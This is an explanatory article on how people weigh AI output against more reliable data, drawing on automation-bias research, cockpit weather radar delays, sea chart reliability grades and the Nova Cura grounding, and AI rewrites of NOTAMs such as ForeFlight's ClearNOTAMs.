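# Training users and designing displays for AI output that is less reliable than the data beside it

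## How people weigh information of unequal reliability

AI decision support gives a person information or advice for a decision that the person still makes. Much of it now comes from large language models (LLMs), which produce text by predicting it piece by piece and can state false things fluently. Clinicians and police officers sign documents that an LLM drafted, and pilots can read AI rewrites of NOTAMs, the heavily abbreviated official notices about closures, outages and hazards. The AI text is often on the same screen as the record it came from, and is usually easier to read but less reliable. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have spent decades studying an older form of this problem, in which an automatic aid and an instrument disagree and a pilot or plant operator has to respond.

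A computer on a hospital ward might show a laboratory report beside an AI summary of it. The report gives the patient's potassium as 6.1 millimoles per litre, well above normal, but a comment adds that red cells burst in the tube and that the laboratory wants a repeat sample. Burst cells leak potassium, so the patient's true level may be normal. The AI summary reads, "Potassium is high at 6.1. Other bloods are normal." This matches the results in the report but omits the comment, so a doctor who reads only the summary may treat a problem the patient does not have.

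The report is higher-trust data for four reasons. A named laboratory issued it and is accountable for it. Its sample number lets staff trace it to a tube and a machine. Laboratory staff regularly test that machine with samples of known content, so they know how often it is wrong and by how much. The time stamp shows how old the result is. The result can still be wrong, and here it probably is, but the people responsible for it have attached a warning about the possible error. The summary is lower-trust output because nobody on the ward knows how often it is wrong and because it may predate the repeat test. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, makes a similar distinction between laboratory analysers and monitors, which supply data for the clinician to interpret, and AI systems, which supply the interpretation. An identified clinician is accountable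 for their own reasoning, while developers, hospitals and users share responsibility for the AI's.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a person's belief about how dependable a system is, while reliance is what the person does with its output. Lee and See (2004) draw this distinction between attitude and behaviour in *Trust in automation*, and list factors that can make the two diverge: workload, self-confidence, lack of time, or an aid that takes more effort to use than it saves. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 300 people to predict which university students would drop out, with help from a simulated AI adviser that was right in 11 of 15 cases. The trust that participants reported in a questionnaire correlated only weakly with how often they followed the advice. A hospital that surveys its doctors about their trust in a summary tool therefore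 learns rather little about how much they rely on it.

Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting output that is right. The older terms, misuse and disuse, come from *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997). Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let a faulty navigation system carry them off course until they ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who refused to use automatic controllers that would have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which multiply when designers set an alarm's threshold without regard to how rarely the dangerous condition occurs. They call it "abuse" when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people left working beside it. A ward system that fills the screen with the AI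 summary and puts the laboratory report three clicks away would probably be an example of abuse.

The goal is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's actual reliability on the task at hand. Lee and See add two concepts, resolution and specificity, that matter for screens showing AI output beside more reliable data. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. If a summary tool is right 99% of the time on short reports and 80% on long ones, but a doctor trusts it about equally on both, resolution is poor. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function and moment rather than to the system as a whole. A doctor who thinks "the ward computer is reliable" has low specificity, and showing the laboratory's number and the AI's sentence in the same typeface does nothing to raise it.

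### Automation bias, even with accurate gauges in view

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. It leads people to make commission errors, in which they act on wrong advice from the aid, and omission errors, in which they miss something because the aid did not report it.

The closest experimental match to the ward screen is a decades-old study that Linda Skitka reported to NASA in *Automation*. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft on a desktop computer, tracking a target with a joystick while they watched a map and four gauges. Half of them also had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told this half that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, and that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the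 aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

These students relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated its accuracy. They guessed that its instructions were correct about 82% of the time, when the real figure was 94%. The aid also improved their overall performance, to about 89 correct responses in 100, compared with 84 for the group without it. Organisations will therefore keep buying such aids, and advising people to ignore them is useless.

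Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 more students. Adding a second crew member, displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction, and training students that they must verify instructions made no difference to either kind of error. Training that explained automation bias reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 under ordinary training, but did not reduce omission errors.

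In another of Skitka's studies, seventy students read about an aircraft in trouble, with the flight computer blaming one engine and the gauges blaming the other. Each question stated how often each source was right, such as 50% of the time for the computer and 80% for the gauges. Students overwhelmingly chose the more reliable source and, on average, showed no preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people who commit commission errors have mostly failed to look at the other source, rather than looked at it and discounted it. The test was easier than using a real display because students worked on paper with nothing else to attend to, and were given reliability figures that real screens seldom show. Still, it suggests that people can weigh unequal sources sensibly when they can see both sources and their error rates.

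Complacency is the related failure to monitor a system closely enough because one assumes it is working. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), argued that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that both depend on where attention goes when several tasks compete for it. That fits Skitka's students, who also had a joystick task to attend to. Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts as well as novices.

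### Measuring reliance

Suppose an AI system produces 100 outputs, of which 90 are right, and a user decides on each.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (90) | 85 | 5 |
| AI wrong (10) | 6 | 4 |

The user accepted 6 of the AI's 10 wrong answers, an over-reliance rate of 60%, and rejected 5 of its 90 correct answers, an under-reliance rate of about 5.6%. The overall agreement rate doesn't show this over-reliance. At 91%, it looks appropriate for a system that is right 90% of the time.

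In the table, even if every rejection of a wrong output led to the correct decision, the user would make 89 correct decisions, one fewer than by accepting everything. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes this pattern in radiology, baggage screening and face matching, and attributes it partly to people's need to contribute something and partly to their low opinion of the AI. The human check can still be worthwhile if some errors are more harmful than others. If accepting a wrong output does 20 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the user's errors do 125 units of harm, compared with 200 for accepting everything.

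A 60% over-reliance rate is plausible. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 hard items on which the AI had low confidence and was wrong 76 times. People who saw the AI's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not. Such simple rates are flawed, though, because they can also count people who had already reached the AI's answer on their own. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore counts only the cases in which the AI's answer and the person's own answer differ. This is a better measure, but the experimenter needs to know what the person would have decided alone.

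### When a check pays

Nobody can check every output, and trying to would waste effort. Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, d the chance that a check finds the error, L the loss if the error goes through, and c the effort of checking, measured in the same units as L. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With one, it is c plus the expected loss from errors the check misses, p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is therefore worthwhile when p × d × L exceeds c.

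Suppose a check takes half a minute (c = 0.5 minutes) and finds 80% of errors (d = 0.8), each of which would take an hour to fix later (L = 60 minutes). If 2% of outputs are wrong, the check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × 60 = 0.96 minutes per output, which is more than the half minute it takes. If only 0.5% are wrong, it saves 0.24 minutes and is not worth doing. The break-even point is about one error in 96 outputs. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) adds a term for redoing the work after a check finds an error. In the simple rule, the time spent on rework is subtracted from L.

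Factories have long used a version of this. The statistician W. Edwards Deming advised inspecting either every incoming part or none, and SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* lists the inputs to that choice: the average fraction defective, the cost of inspecting one part and the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. Checking can be excessive. In a scenario from *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), where the decision-makers were AI models, six of the seven models ran a test that cost 0.30 and cut the expected loss by only 0.046.

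When an error could cause a very large loss, checking can be worthwhile even if errors are rare. If L is 1,000 hours instead of one, and only one output in 10,000 is wrong, the same half-minute check saves 4.8 minutes on average, nearly ten times the time it takes. So a pilot should confirm a runway closure in the official notice even if the AI rewrite has never been wrong before.

Deming's factory managers can calculate p from their records, but the person at the screen usually has to guess it. With an error rate of 2%, about 36% of new users would see no errors in their first 50 outputs. People also misjudge d. The 2026 experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* gave 36 participants programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced silent defects, meaning faults with no visible sign. Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident, because they spent c on generic checks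 that could not have exposed them.

People check less as errors become rarer, and up to a point they are right to. They can usually choose how long to check. Suppose the chance of finding an error after s minutes is 1 − e^(−s/κ), which rises quickly and then flattens. If half a minute of checking catches 80% of errors, κ is about 0.31 minutes. The checking time that minimises the total time lost to checking and to escaped errors is then κ × ln(pL/κ), where p is the error rate and L is the time lost to each escaped error, here about 60 minutes. The best checking time is 25 seconds at an error rate of 2% and 12 seconds at 1%, and in both cases about 5 errors per 1,000 outputs escape. Halving the error rate therefore saves the user time but does not reduce escaped errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which models the time people spend checking AI work, finds that above a threshold error rate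 a better AI does not reduce escaped errors, and that under some assumptions it lets slightly more through.

The preceding case assumes a well-informed user. In one of the worked cases in *Counting the Bandages*, a user who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are appears to save about 12 minutes per task, and a manager who measured only time would record a success. On the curve above, with a true error rate of 2%, this user would not check at all, and all 20 errors per 1,000 outputs would go uncaught, about four times as many as a well-informed user lets through.

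Each check also catches less when errors are rare, so d falls along with p. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) measured this "prevalence effect" in people labelling images and found that they missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. In one condition, where 10% of images held a target, individuals missed more than half of the targets. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) infers that verifying highly accurate output can take more resources, though one would expect it to take fewer. Volume adds to the problem. If AI triples the number of applications reaching a review agency and better screening halves its error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half.

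### What is different about an AI rewrite

An AI rewrite, which restates source data in a shorter or plainer form, makes both p and d harder to judge. Readers easily mistake fluent wording for accuracy. A clerk who has not understood a laboratory report will often write something halting or odd, which gives readers a clue to the problem, but an LLM's prose is equally smooth when it is wrong. Wording can also affect how advice is received, regardless of its quality. Lee and See cite work in which "You should definitely do this" appealed to dominant users and "Perhaps you should do this" to submissive ones. A confidence score beside the text would help only if it matched the real error rate.

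Clearer presentation can raise confidence without improving judgment. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, built a display that showed what a task required and what the AI agent had assumed. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully. The display's content seems to matter more. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared ways of presenting an AI assistant's help to people judging factual claims on which the model had low confidence. Showing only the evidence the AI had gathered, alongside search results, raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's judgment was right and did not reduce accuracy when it was wrong. Displays that included the AI's judgment raised accuracy most when that judgment was right and reduced it most when it was wrong.

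Longer texts are also harder to spot-check. Suppose half of all AI texts are clean and the other half contain two false claims each. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) calculates that to be 80% sure a text that passes a spot check is clean, a reader must check 5 claims in a 10-claim text but 40 in an 80-claim text. For 90%, the figures are 7 and 53, and few people who open a document to save time will check 53 claims.

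All of that concerns claims present in the text. The ward summary's fault was that it left out the comment about burst cells. Shortening a source is liable to drop its warnings, caveats and gaps, because they interrupt the main message. A doctor could trace both sentences of the summary back to the report and find them correct. Links from each sentence to its source would not help much, because a missing warning has no sentence to carry a link. This is an omission error in Skitka's sense, the kind her training did not reduce.

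The only dependable way to find an omission is to read the source, which is the work the summary was meant to save. If the full report takes three minutes to read, with d and L as before, reading it is worthwhile only when more than about 6% of summaries leave out something that matters. For routine records, a sensible reader will often not check for such omissions. When an omission could lead to the loss of a patient or an aircraft, the reader has to read the source anyway.

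## Weather images in the cockpit and depths on sea charts

The AI summary of the potassium result had no mark to warn the doctor that it was less reliable than the report beside it. Two older displays do mark their less reliable data. Many small aircraft have a screen that shows weather radar images and their age, and electronic sea charts contain grades for the surveys behind their depths. Both displays also show the position of the aircraft or ship, which satellite navigation fixes to within metres, but a storm or reef shown nearby can be hundreds of metres, or several miles, from where it appears.

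### How a radar image ages

The weather images come from NEXRAD (Next Generation Radar), a network of 159 radars according to Hughes (2018), a writer for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A weather service combines scans from many radars into one picture, called a mosaic, and transmits it to aircraft over a data link. On the cockpit display, the aircraft symbol moves continuously across the mosaic, but the storms shown there stay in place until the next picture arrives.

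Suppose the radar nearest a storm scans the sky from 2:00 to 2:05. The service makes a mosaic at 2:07, and the cockpit receives it a minute later. The display shows an age of one minute because it counts from when the mosaic was made, but the radar may have measured the storm eight minutes ago. At 2:12 the service makes another mosaic, reusing the old scan if the next one from that radar has not arrived. In that case, the display at 2:13 again shows an age of one minute, although the measurement is up to 13 minutes old.

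The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB (2012), warned pilots in a safety alert that the oldest data in a weather mosaic could, in extreme cases, be 15 to 20 minutes older than the age on the display. The NTSB did not think such cases were typical, but the alert cites two fatal accidents in which the delay was much shorter. In one, a Piper flew into a developing rain shower and broke up, killing the pilot and four passengers. According to the pilots' association AOPA, the last three images the pilot received should each have shown an age of one minute, when the conditions in them were six, seven and almost eight minutes old. The other accident involved a helicopter. CNN's *NTSB* (2012), a news report on the alert, says that pilot's weather data was about five minutes old and that some firms advertised their images as "real time". Neither pilot survived, so the NTSB could say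 only that they may have misinterpreted the time stamp.

If a storm is moving at 30 knots, or 30 nautical miles an hour, a 15-minute-old image shows it 7.5 nautical miles from where it is now. A pilot who knows the image's true age and the storm's speed can correct for this, at least roughly. But if the display gives an age of one minute and the true age is eight, the pilot will shift the storm by half a mile when it has moved four. Storms also grow, and shifting the old outline doesn't correct for that.

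The age indicator was therefore worst for the pilots who checked it. They needed the age of the oldest scan near their route, but the display showed the age of the picture. Checking the indicator more often could not have exposed the error. A hospital could make the same mistake with an AI summary by showing when the AI wrote it but not when a nurse drew the blood.

### Teaching pilots to allow for the delay

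Under FAA guidance, pilots may use the images for strategic decisions, such as planning a route around a whole area of severe weather, but should not use them for tactical ones, such as picking a way between the storm cells inside it (Blickensderfer, Lanicci and colleagues, 2015, *Training General Aviation Pilots for Convective Weather Situations*).

The arithmetic supports this rule. Suppose two storm cells are moving east at 30 knots with a gap of 10 nautical miles between them. A pilot flying north aims for the middle of the gap, five miles from either cell. If the image is 15 minutes old, the western cell has moved 7.5 miles, and the pilot is heading for a point 2.5 miles inside it. The same error would matter much less for a pilot passing 40 miles from the cells.

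However, Blickensderfer and colleagues cite a study by Latorella and Chamberlain in which pilots believed cockpit weather displays were suitable for navigating through an area of severe weather. Having such a display also made the flight seem less risky to them.

A sharper image can make this worse. In *The Effects of NexRad Graphical Data Resolution and Direct Weather Viewing*, Beringer and Ball (2004) had 32 pilots fly a simulator towards Albuquerque as heavy rain moved in. Three groups had NEXRAD images, at resolutions of 8, 4 and 2 kilometres respectively, and a fourth had none. Pilots with the higher-resolution images were more likely to fly close to severe cells, and pilots with any NEXRAD display spent less time looking out of the window. Finer detail makes the edge of a storm look more exact without making the image any more recent.

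Blickensderfer and colleagues tested whether a short course could improve pilots' understanding. Their 91 pilots had a median of 520 flying hours, and fewer than half had used NEXRAD in a cockpit. Most of them attended a lecture of about 90 minutes on how the radars work, the limits of the images and how storms develop, and then worked through two practice flights on paper. A small control group watched and discussed a general video about aviation weather. All the pilots took a 28-question test on radar and a 15-question test about an imaginary flight, both before and after these sessions. One of the imaginary flights was from Louisiana to Alabama, and thunderstorms began to form along the route an hour after take-off.

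The trained pilots improved on both tests and did better afterwards than the control group. This is fairly good evidence that pilots lacked the knowledge and that two hours of teaching can supply it. It is weaker evidence about what pilots would do in the air, because they took the second test on paper, after lunch on the same day. The researchers also drew the control group entirely from central Florida instead of assigning pilots at random.

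Knowing about the delay has not stopped the accidents. A writer for Aviation Week thought it unlikely that any current pilot was unaware of the delay, but found 13 accidents in the NTSB's database whose analysis mentioned NEXRAD, eight of them losses of control in flight. The count can't show whether the images do more harm than good, because storms that pilots avoid go unreported.

Simulator studies suggest another reason an age mark may not be enough. Ahlstrom and Racine (2020), in *An Assessment of Time-Based Active Reminders on Weather Related Behavior*, analysed 49 pilots' simulated flights up a narrowing fjord in Alaska, past a thunderstorm. The researchers had told the pilots about the FAA's advice to stay at least 20 miles from severe storms. A clock on the weather display counted down the time until the aircraft would cross that 20-mile line. The clock appeared 10 miles before the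 line for one group and 20 miles before it for the other.

The extra warning made no important difference. Both groups flew too close to hazardous rain, at an average distance that the researchers put between 10 and 17 miles. The test was hard because mountains left no room to pass the storm at 20 miles, so pilots who wanted to follow the advice had to turn back or divert. But delay cannot explain how close the pilots flew, because the storm was stationary and even an old image would have shown it in roughly the right place.

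An earlier experiment by Ahlstrom and colleagues offers a better explanation, which is that pilots misjudge distances on the display. Pilots said they had meant to stay 20 miles from the storm, yet their closest approach averaged about five nautical miles. When the researchers asked whether they had come within 20 miles, only 33% of the pilots in one group answered correctly, compared with 63% in a group whose display showed a line when they came that close. People who misjudge a distance on a map by this much are unlikely to do well with an age mark, which is harder to use because they must convert minutes into miles and mentally move the storm in the right direction before judging the distance.

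The US National Center for Atmospheric Research proposed to do this for pilots with "NEXRAD Valid Now", a concept that uses past radar data to estimate where the rain is at present. Ahlstrom and Racine report that, in selected cases, the estimated edge of a storm was within about 1.5 miles of its real position. A storm moving at 30 knots covers that distance in three minutes, so the estimate should be more accurate than a raw image that is much older than that. But the pilot now sees a calculation instead of a measurement, and a pilot who doesn't know this may trust its edges too much. The researchers therefore planned to find out whether pilots would trust the new image and how inaccurate their own judgements would be when using it. Their first question was whether pilots recognise that the ordinary image is delayed.

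### How a sea chart grades its own depths

Ships' officers have a similar problem with depths. Many ships now navigate with an Electronic Chart Display and Information System (ECDIS), which shows the ship's position on a digital chart. The official charts come from the national hydrographic offices responsible for surveying each country's waters. The navigator can switch many of a digital chart's layers on or off.

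One layer holds the "category of zone of confidence", or CATZOC, which grades the survey data in each area of the chart. The Dutch Safety Board's *Digital navigation* (2017) lists the grades. The table gives the depth errors for water 30 metres deep.

| Grade | Position error | Depth error at 30 m | Search of the seabed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | ±5 m | ±0.8 m | Full; surveyors found all significant features |
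| A2 | ±20 m | ±1.6 m | Full; surveyors found all significant features |
| B | ±50 m | ±1.6 m | Not full; uncharted hazards unlikely but possible |
| C | ±500 m | ±3.5 m | Not full; depths may differ from the chart |
| D | Worse than C | Worse than C | Not full; depths may differ greatly |
| U | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |

The depth error for grade A1 is half a metre plus 1% of the depth, and for grade C it is two metres plus 5%. Most systems show the grades on screen as small groups of stars, from six for A1 down to two for D, with a letter U where nobody has assessed the data.

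The position error can matter far more than the depth error. At a charted depth of 112 metres, grade C allows a depth error of 7.6 metres, which is no threat to a ship that needs six metres of water. But grade C also allows a charted reef to be 500 metres from its real position. A navigator who thinks the grade covers only depth will miss this greater danger.

### The grounding of the Nova Cura

On 20 April 2016 the Dutch freighter Nova Cura was carrying 4,400 tonnes of steel through the strait between the Greek island of Lesbos and Turkey. The second mate had planned a route west of the island, bound for Izmir. When the destination changed to Aliaga, the captain chose a northern route that was two hours shorter so that the ship could load a container there the same day. He didn't repeat the full voyage planning for the new route.

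The chart showed a shallow area, Lamnas Reef, close to this route. The first mate pointed out to the captain that a waypoint was only 415 metres from the reef, and together they moved the waypoint to between 500 and 600 metres away. At 9:55 the ship shuddered and stopped. The display gave the depth as 112 metres, but from the side of the bridge the captain could see rocks through the clear water. The ship was a total loss.

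The reef was about 400 metres south of its charted position. In 2004 the Greek hydrographic service had digitised the paper chart, which was based on a 1967 survey. The service had few survey ships and prioritised the approaches to major ports, so it reused the old data and graded the chart U. A regional centre validated such charts before distribution, but it mainly checked their format and consistency and did not test whether the depths were correct. The chart had an accountable issuer and a traceable origin, but nobody knew its error rate.

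The captain and the second mate did not know about the grade. The Dutch Safety Board found that they were unfamiliar with the concept of CATZOC, although the captain had 26 years at sea and the officers had taken an ECDIS course. The display left the CATZOC layer off by default, and an officer had to find it through a menu. A paper chart, by contrast, always has a printed diagram showing where its survey data came from.

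Leaving the layer on all the time clutters the chart with symbols. The Board recommends switching it on briefly while planning, and again whenever the route changes. This advice is reasonable, but only officers who think to look for the warning will see it. Designers who highlight doubtful words in AI text face a similar choice between keeping the marks always visible and keeping the page easy to read.

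Zooming in makes the problem worse, as finer radar images did for pilots. On the zoomed-in chart, the Nova Cura appeared to be a comfortable distance from the reef, and the officers could measure the gap on the screen to within a few metres. Satellite navigation had placed the ship correctly, but the reef was charted about 400 metres from its true position.

The crew had other sources of information besides the chart, and the Board gives them considerable weight. Two lighthouses on Lesbos show coloured light over the dangerous area, and the ship grounded where their red and green sectors overlap. The captain had seen the lights but thought that one of them was for a different shoal. The printed sailing directions also described the danger, but nobody had consulted them for the new route. A British paper chart, based partly on satellite images, showed shallow water where the ship struck. On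 the Nova Cura's own screen, the shallow area stopped abruptly at the line where the Greek chart met the Turkish one. The officers saw nothing unusual in this, although a real reef would not end that way. The Board concludes that with adequate planning the ship would not have been there, even with the reef misplaced on the chart.

This seems right, but it does not excuse the display. The officers had noticed the reef and given it more room, so they would probably have responded to a warning that its position was uncertain. The letter U might not have been that warning, because it means only that nobody has assessed the data, and a navigator can't tell from it whether to stay 500 metres away or five kilometres. Even a clear grade combines position, depth and coverage in one mark, whereas intelligence services usually grade a source and its information separately.

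The crew's ignorance was not unusual. The International Hydrographic Organization (IHO), which sets chart standards, surveyed more than 600 mariners about CATZOC. Hydro International's *Safe Navigation with Uncertain Hydrographic Data* reports that they did not understand it well and did not like it. The IHO later published a guide for mariners. Its announcement, *New guide on accuracy of depth information in Electronic Navigational Charts* (2020), gives the error as up to 500 metres in position and seven metres in depth. A navigator can compare a planned route with those figures much more easily than with a row of stars.

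The Board also asked shipowners to check whether their officers knew about CATZOC, and urged the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, to improve the default view. It wanted the IHO to set conditions on the age and reliability of the data in digital charts, because a modern screen leads people to assume the survey is modern too.

A chart system could do some of this checking itself. It already holds the planned route, the charted reef and the grade, so it could warn the navigator whenever the route passes closer to a hazard than the possible position error. For a route 400 metres from a reef, it would give a warning in a C area but not in an A1 area. An unassessed area has no error figure, so the system would have to assume a large one. That might produce so many warnings in poorly surveyed waters that officers would learn to ignore them, so the designer would have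 to choose the assumed error carefully.

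## AI rewrites of notices to pilots

Pilots can miss a warning in the notices they receive before a flight, called NOTAMs, because there are so many. A pilot must become familiar with every NOTAM that applies to the flight. According to International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) figures cited by The Weather Company, an aviation weather provider, a medium-range flight has 30 pages of NOTAMs, with 15 notices on each page. ICAO is the UN agency for aviation. At three seconds a notice, a pilot needs more than 20 minutes to read them all.

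Many of these notices have no bearing on the flight. Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the NTSB, once came across one about birds near the Charlotte airport and asked when there were ever no birds near an airport. The notices are also written in a code of capitals and contractions that dates from the teletype, and the code is inconsistent. AIN's *Notams on the Cusp of Finally Getting Fixed* points out that "act" means "activated" on its own but "activity" after "volcanic".

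AI can rewrite each notice in plain English and sort the list so that important notices come first. Companies often sell these two functions together, but the functions fail in different ways. A pilot who can easily check a rewrite may have no practical way to check the sorting.

### The runway closure at San Francisco

On the night of 7 July 2017, an Air Canada Airbus A320 had clearance to land on runway 28R at San Francisco. The crew lined up with taxiway C instead, where four airliners were waiting to take off. The Airbus flew over the first of them at about 100 feet. The crew then broke off the landing, but the aircraft sank to 60 feet before it climbed. It passed an estimated 10 to 20 feet above the second airliner.

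The parallel runway, 28L, had closed at 23:00 for nine hours. A crew who had forgotten this and expected two open runways could mistake 28R for 28L and the taxiway for 28R. The closure notice was on page eight of the crew's 27-page briefing package, after 14 less urgent notices, six of them about cranes. The words for "runway" and "closed" were in bold, with "NEW" in red beside them. The closure also appeared in the airport information the crew received in the cockpit, in the middle of 14 unbroken lines of capitals.

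The first officer could not recall reading the notice. The captain told investigators he had seen it before the flight, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, but the NTSB concluded he did not recall it when he needed it. The contributing factors quoted in Max Trescott's *NTSB Report on Air Canada 759 Taxiway Incident at SFO* (2018) include the airline's "ineffective presentation" of NOTAM information, along with fatigue and the crew's failure to tune a radio aid that would have shown they were not lined up with the runway.

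The incident is weaker evidence for plain-language rewrites than it may seem, because a closed runway is one of the easiest things to read in NOTAM code and the captain had apparently understood the notice. The problem was the notice's place in the list and the hours between the briefing in Toronto and the landing in California. The NTSB noted that people remember the first and last items in a series better than the middle ones. Moving the closure to the top of the list, or repeating it prominently just before the approach, would probably have helped this crew more than translating it into plain language.

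### ClearNOTAMs, Smart NOTAMs and the OpsGroup prototype

ForeFlight is an app that pilots use to plan flights and read charts and notices. Its ClearNOTAMs feature, which ForeFlight (2026) announced on 14 July, makes an AI summary the primary text of each notice. A pilot can tap to see the official version beside it. The company claims that "extensive automated cross checks" protect the accuracy of the summaries. It also reports that early users spent significantly less time on notices and felt more confident that they understood them. The announcement gives no figures to support these claims. The pilots' confidence is weak evidence of understanding, since the display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested raised confidence without meaningfully changing accuracy.

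If a summary fails the automated checks, or the system has not finished processing a new notice, the app shows only the official text, according to AVweb's *ForeFlight Adds AI Summaries For NOTAMs*. This precaution is sensible, but the notices left in code will tend to be the newest ones and those that are hardest for the AI to summarize, and a pilot used to plain English may well skip them. Pilots should learn to read these notices first. The app could help by stating why a notice has no summary, because pilots should treat a notice issued ten minutes ago differently from one whose summary failed the checks.

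Pilots can also turn the feature off, put the official text first, or press a button to report a suspected error. ForeFlight told AVweb that the notice then returns to its original form for the pilot who reported it, while a review team investigates. Other pilots may therefore keep seeing the suspect summary until the team acts. Withdrawing it from everyone after the first report would be safer, and a mistaken report would at worst make some pilots read one notice in code.

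ForeFlight also has a marketing page that opens with a joke notice written in NOTAM code. Part of the notice warns that the AI translation is only supplemental and that the pilot remains responsible for reviewing the official source. Pilots who have trouble reading the code most need this warning but are the least likely to understand it. The plain-English description further down the page promises "reliable AI translations" and does not repeat the warning.

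The Weather Company's Smart NOTAMs, released in 2025, are mainly for dispatchers, the airline staff who plan and follow flights. The AI groups notices by subject, picks out those it rates as priorities and summarises them. In AviationPros' *The Weather Company Debuts Smart NOTAMs to Save Time in the Cockpit* (2025), the company's vice-president for aviation, Ravi Vanmali, described automatic scoring that flags possible false statements, and records that trace each summary to its source notices. He called the feature an aid to the review process, not a replacement for it. Yet the company promises on its website that pilots "no longer need to scroll through every message" to find the ones that apply, and a dispatcher who believes this will not do the review that Vanmali assumes.

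Both products developed ideas that OpsGroup, an association of people who work in flight operations, had tried in May 2023. About 300 people, 175 of them pilots, spent five days designing a prototype for airlines to build on. FlightGlobal reports that the prototype's AI tagged each notice from a list of 50 phrases that pilots find most valuable, such as "runway closed", and wrote a plain summary. The system then put critical notices first and moved the rest, which the group called "dark NOTAMs", to an appendix. OpsGroup claimed that AI could understand a NOTAM with high reliability.

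| | OpsGroup prototype | Smart NOTAMs | ClearNOTAMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main users | Airline operations centres | Dispatchers | Individual pilots |
| AI rewrites notices | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who or what sets the order | AI tags, then sorting rules | AI | The pilot, with filters and pins |
| Less important notices | In an appendix | Lower priority, still available | In the list unless the pilot filters them out |

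An airline can review a fixed list of 50 tags more easily than a general instruction to find what matters. It can see which tags put a notice in the appendix, question those choices, and test the tagging on notices its own staff have labelled. But an unusual hazard may fit none of the tags.

### One notice in code and in English

Here is a short notice for the airport at Homer, Alaska: "HOM RWY 04/22 CLSD 2606171200-2606172359".

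HOM is the airport, RWY means runway and CLSD means closed. The runway has two numbers because pilots can land on it from either end, heading roughly 040 degrees or 220 degrees. Each group of ten digits gives the year, month, day, hour and minute in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which aviation uses worldwide. Alaska is eight hours behind UTC in June. A correct rewrite would be: "Homer: runway 04/22 closed on 17 June 2026, 12:00 to 23:59 UTC (4:00 a.m. to 3:59 p.m. local time)."

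An AI could get this wrong in several ways, all of them in perfectly good English.

| Error | What the pilot reads | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong runway | "Runway 04/12 closed" | The pilot plans to land on 04/22 |
| Half the runway's name | "Runway 04 closed" | The pilot plans to land from the other end, on 22 |
| Lost end time | "Closed from 4 a.m. on 17 June" | A pilot due at 5 p.m. cancels for no reason |
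| UTC mistaken for local time | "Closed from noon to 11:59 p.m." | A pilot due at 9 a.m. expects an open runway |
| Winter time difference | "Closed from 3 a.m. to 2:59 p.m." | A pilot due at 3:30 p.m. arrives half an hour too early |

A pilot who opens the official text and reads the code will spot the wrong runway at once. The errors in local time are harder to catch because the pilot has to redo the conversion. A rewrite should therefore keep the UTC times next to the local ones. Ordinary software can copy the runway and convert the times by fixed rules, so neither task needs a language model.

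Dani, Maheswaran and Desarkar (2025) found in *Semantics-Aware Prompting for Translating NOtices To AirMen* that models given raw NOTAMs often got airport names, abbreviations and times wrong, so the researchers decoded those with rules before giving the text to the model. Even the human translations in their test had gaps. One notice announced snow removal at Savoonga, Alaska, starting at 00:22 UTC on 9 December 2021. The expert's translation gives "12.22 am" with no time zone. A reader who took that as local time would be off by nine hours, because the work began at 3:22 p.m. on 8 December in Savoonga.

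Three of the five AI versions of the same notice left out that the work covered all surfaces. Another described work in progress as complete, which could lead a pilot to expect a clear runway while snowploughs were still on it. A program that compared the numbers in the summary with those in the notice would miss that mistake, because the airport and the starting time were right.

A rewrite can also add information. A long notice about ice and frost at Spokane lists taxiways G1, G2, G3, G5 and G6. The researchers present one translation as an improvement because it restores a detail about de-icing liquid that an earlier attempt dropped. But it shortens the list to "G1 to G6", which includes a G4 that the notice doesn't mention.

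### Bad translations and hidden notices

Anyone who opens the notice and can read it can see all the mistakes above. A sorting mistake is harder to catch because the pilot has no reason to open the notice. If software had filed the San Francisco closure under low-priority items, the crew would still have missed it, even with every line at the top of the list translated perfectly.

A reader commenting on *Jeppesen ForeFlight Adds AI-Decoded NOTAMs Feature* (Niles, 2026) expected to verify quickly that the notices on a list were relevant, but thought that verifying that none were missing would take much longer. At ICAO's figure of three seconds per notice, a list of 60 takes three minutes to scan, which is reasonable before most flights. A list of 450 takes over 22 minutes, and few people will spend that long just to check the software.

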